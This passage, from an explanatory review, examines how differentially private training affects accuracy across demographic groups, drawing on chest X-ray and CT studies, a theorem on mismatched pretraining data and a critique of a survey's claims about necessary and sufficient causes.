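| 70 to 79 | 48,864 | 88.7 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 88.2 | 2.7 | 6.9 |

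At ε = 7.89, accuracy fell by almost the same amount for men and women, and losses across the age groups differed by less than 1 point. Accuracy fell least for patients under 30, although they supplied fewer than 3% of the images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that younger patients' X-rays are easier to read, partly because these patients can cooperate better during imaging.

Losses in accuracy were slightly less even across groups. The advantage for patients under 30 grew from 4.0 points without privacy to 5.5 points at ε = 7.89 and 7.1 points at ε = 0.29. Women's advantage over men grew from 0.3 to 0.7 and then 1.4 points.

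The size of the loss also varied between conditions, from 1.6 to 3.8 points at ε = 7.89. It had almost no correlation with the number of images showing the condition (0.06). Conditions on which the non-private model performed worse tended to lose more, but the correlation was moderate (0.44) and there were only eight conditions.

The privacy guarantee covers a single image, and the hospital had more than four images per patient on average. For a patient with four images, the guarantee weakens from ε = 7.89 to about ε = 32.

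The same study also tested pancreatic cancer detection on a much smaller dataset of 1,625 abdominal CT scans, with 975 for training and no pretraining. At ε = 1.06, AUC-ROC fell by 3.3 points for men and 5.5 for women, compared with 4.8 and 4.7 in the X-ray data at the same ε. This fits the idea that more data make losses more equal, but the evidence is weak because the CT test set had only about 127 women, the results come from three training runs, and the two experiments also differed in task and pretraining.

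Berrada and colleagues pretrained a network on 14 million everyday photographs from ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on chest X-rays. Overall losses were small:

| Dataset | X-rays | AUC-ROC without privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,000 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 86.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 | 81.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 |

For each subgroup, they calculated how far its AUC-ROC fell below that of all patients, with and without privacy. This directly tests for equal loss, because equal losses would leave the difference unchanged. They averaged 20 runs for subgroups defined by age, sex, race and some combinations of these. At ε = 8, the changes in this difference clustered around zero, with more variation among small subgroups.

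When a private model loses only 1 or 2 points of accuracy overall, there is little loss to divide unequally. Berrada and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found large disparities because their private models were much less accurate than non-private ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Demelius and colleagues' experiment on CelebA, a tuned private model lost less than 2 points of overall accuracy, but the accuracy gap between people with and without glasses grew by nearly 4 points. Berrada and colleagues also warn that subgroups may need a minimum size for their result to hold.

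Neither medical study separates the effect of pretraining from that of a large private dataset, though Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that pretraining improved the private X-ray model and seemed to help under-represented groups most. The non-private model gained little from it. As with the public data in PATE, the privacy guarantee does not cover anyone in the pretraining data.

### When the pretraining data differ

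Pretraining helps less if what the network has learned does not suit the private data. Xu and Chen proved this for the same kind of two-layer network as in their theorem on feature-to-noise ratios. They assumed that the features identifying each class point in one direction in the public data and that the private data rotate them by an angle θ. The bound on the fine-tuned model's test loss contains the loss at the start of fine-tuning, which is

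½ ln(1 + e^(b − a cos θ)) + ½ ln(1 + e^(b − a cos θ + a sin θ))

Here a measures how strongly the pretrained network responds to a class's feature, and b how strongly it responds to irrelevant noise. With a = 4 and b = 0, the starting loss is 0.02 with no rotation, 0.38 at 45 degrees and 1.23 at 67.5 degrees. A model that gives each of two classes a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69, so at 67.5 degrees the pretrained model starts out worse than guessing.

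More fine-tuning steps reduce the effect of a bad starting point, but they also require more noise for the same ε. Xu and Chen conclude that pretraining can do worse than training from scratch. However, they compare upper bounds, so their result shows that pretraining might hurt but doesn't prove that it does in any particular case.

They tested the effect by pretraining on ordinary images and fine-tuning privately on rotated ones, at ε = 3. The table gives test accuracy.

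| Rotation | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

ResNet-18, the larger network, gained the most from pretraining on matching images and lost the most when the images differed. The table supports the claim that pretraining helps less when the images differ, but not that it hurts, because it doesn't include a model trained from scratch on the same rotated images.

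Berrada and colleagues obtained accurate private models for chest X-rays using a network first trained on everyday photographs, even though these two kinds of image differ at least as much as upright and rotated photographs do. This was probably because the network needed new outputs for the medical conditions, so it did not start with confident but wrong predictions. It could still reuse its ability to detect edges and textures. In Xu and Chen's model, by contrast, the classes stay the same, and rotation can make one class's feature look like the other's.

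The theorem's formula shows how pretraining could make losses unequal, although the theorem does not compare demographic groups. In the example at 67.5 degrees, the starting loss is 0.20 for one class and 2.27 for the other. Public data could create a similar imbalance between groups of people. Xu and Chen note that more than 45% of the images in ImageNet come from the United States, and 3% from China and India combined. Private models might therefore benefit less from pretraining when they classify images from China and India, though no experiment described here tested this.

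### Necessary and sufficient causes

Yao and Juarez used the studies in their survey to ask which factors are necessary for privacy to widen the gap between groups, and which are sufficient. They judged that noise is necessary, and that small datasets and unequal distances to the decision boundary are likely necessary. They concluded that unequal group sizes are not necessary, citing evidence such as the test on sex-balanced Adult data. They also concluded that a small dataset and unequal distances are likely sufficient together.

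That last step does not follow, because causes that are each necessary may not be sufficient together. Fire needs both fuel and oxygen, but a log surrounded by air does not ignite by itself. A list of all the known necessary causes may still omit an unknown one, and the survey found too little evidence about several factors, including input length and data quality.

Tran and colleagues' theorem, covered earlier, is a counterexample. For linear models with squared loss, output perturbation raises every group's expected loss equally if the groups' input vectors have the same average squared length, regardless of the dataset's size or each group's distance from the boundary.

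Groups can also lose equal accuracy when both supposed causes of unequal loss are present. Suppose the bank has so few records that privacy noise can change applicants' scores by up to 0.2. In each of two groups, 10% of applicants are 0.1 from the approval threshold. The rest are 1 away in group A and 5 away in group B. The average distances are very different, but noise can change decisions only for the 10% near the threshold. Both groups can therefore lose the same accuracy.

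The claims about necessity have problems too. Two groups can be equally far from the boundary and still lose different amounts of accuracy, although Yao and Juarez argue that noise should affect them equally. Noise in the parameters changes the scores of longer input vectors more. Suppose every applicant's score is on the correct side of the threshold by 0.3, and the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.2. The noise flips 7% of predictions for inputs of length 1 and 31% for inputs of length 3, so a group with longer inputs would lose far more accuracy.

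Part of a private algorithm's unequal effect on accuracy can come from clipping rather than noise. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit experiment, clipping alone lowered accuracy on the rare eights by 4 points, though that run was not private because differential privacy requires noise.

The term "small" is imprecise in the claim about dataset size, because no single number of records is enough for every population. For a fixed population, model and privacy budget, the bound for output perturbation shows that losses shrink as the dataset grows. But in Sanyal and colleagues' setting, a dataset of any size can have too few records from each rare subpopulation.

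Researchers could test the survey's claim about sufficiency by varying dataset size and distance to the boundary separately while keeping input lengths, group sizes and ε fixed. Yao and Juarez found no study that had measured the relative importance of the factors in this way.
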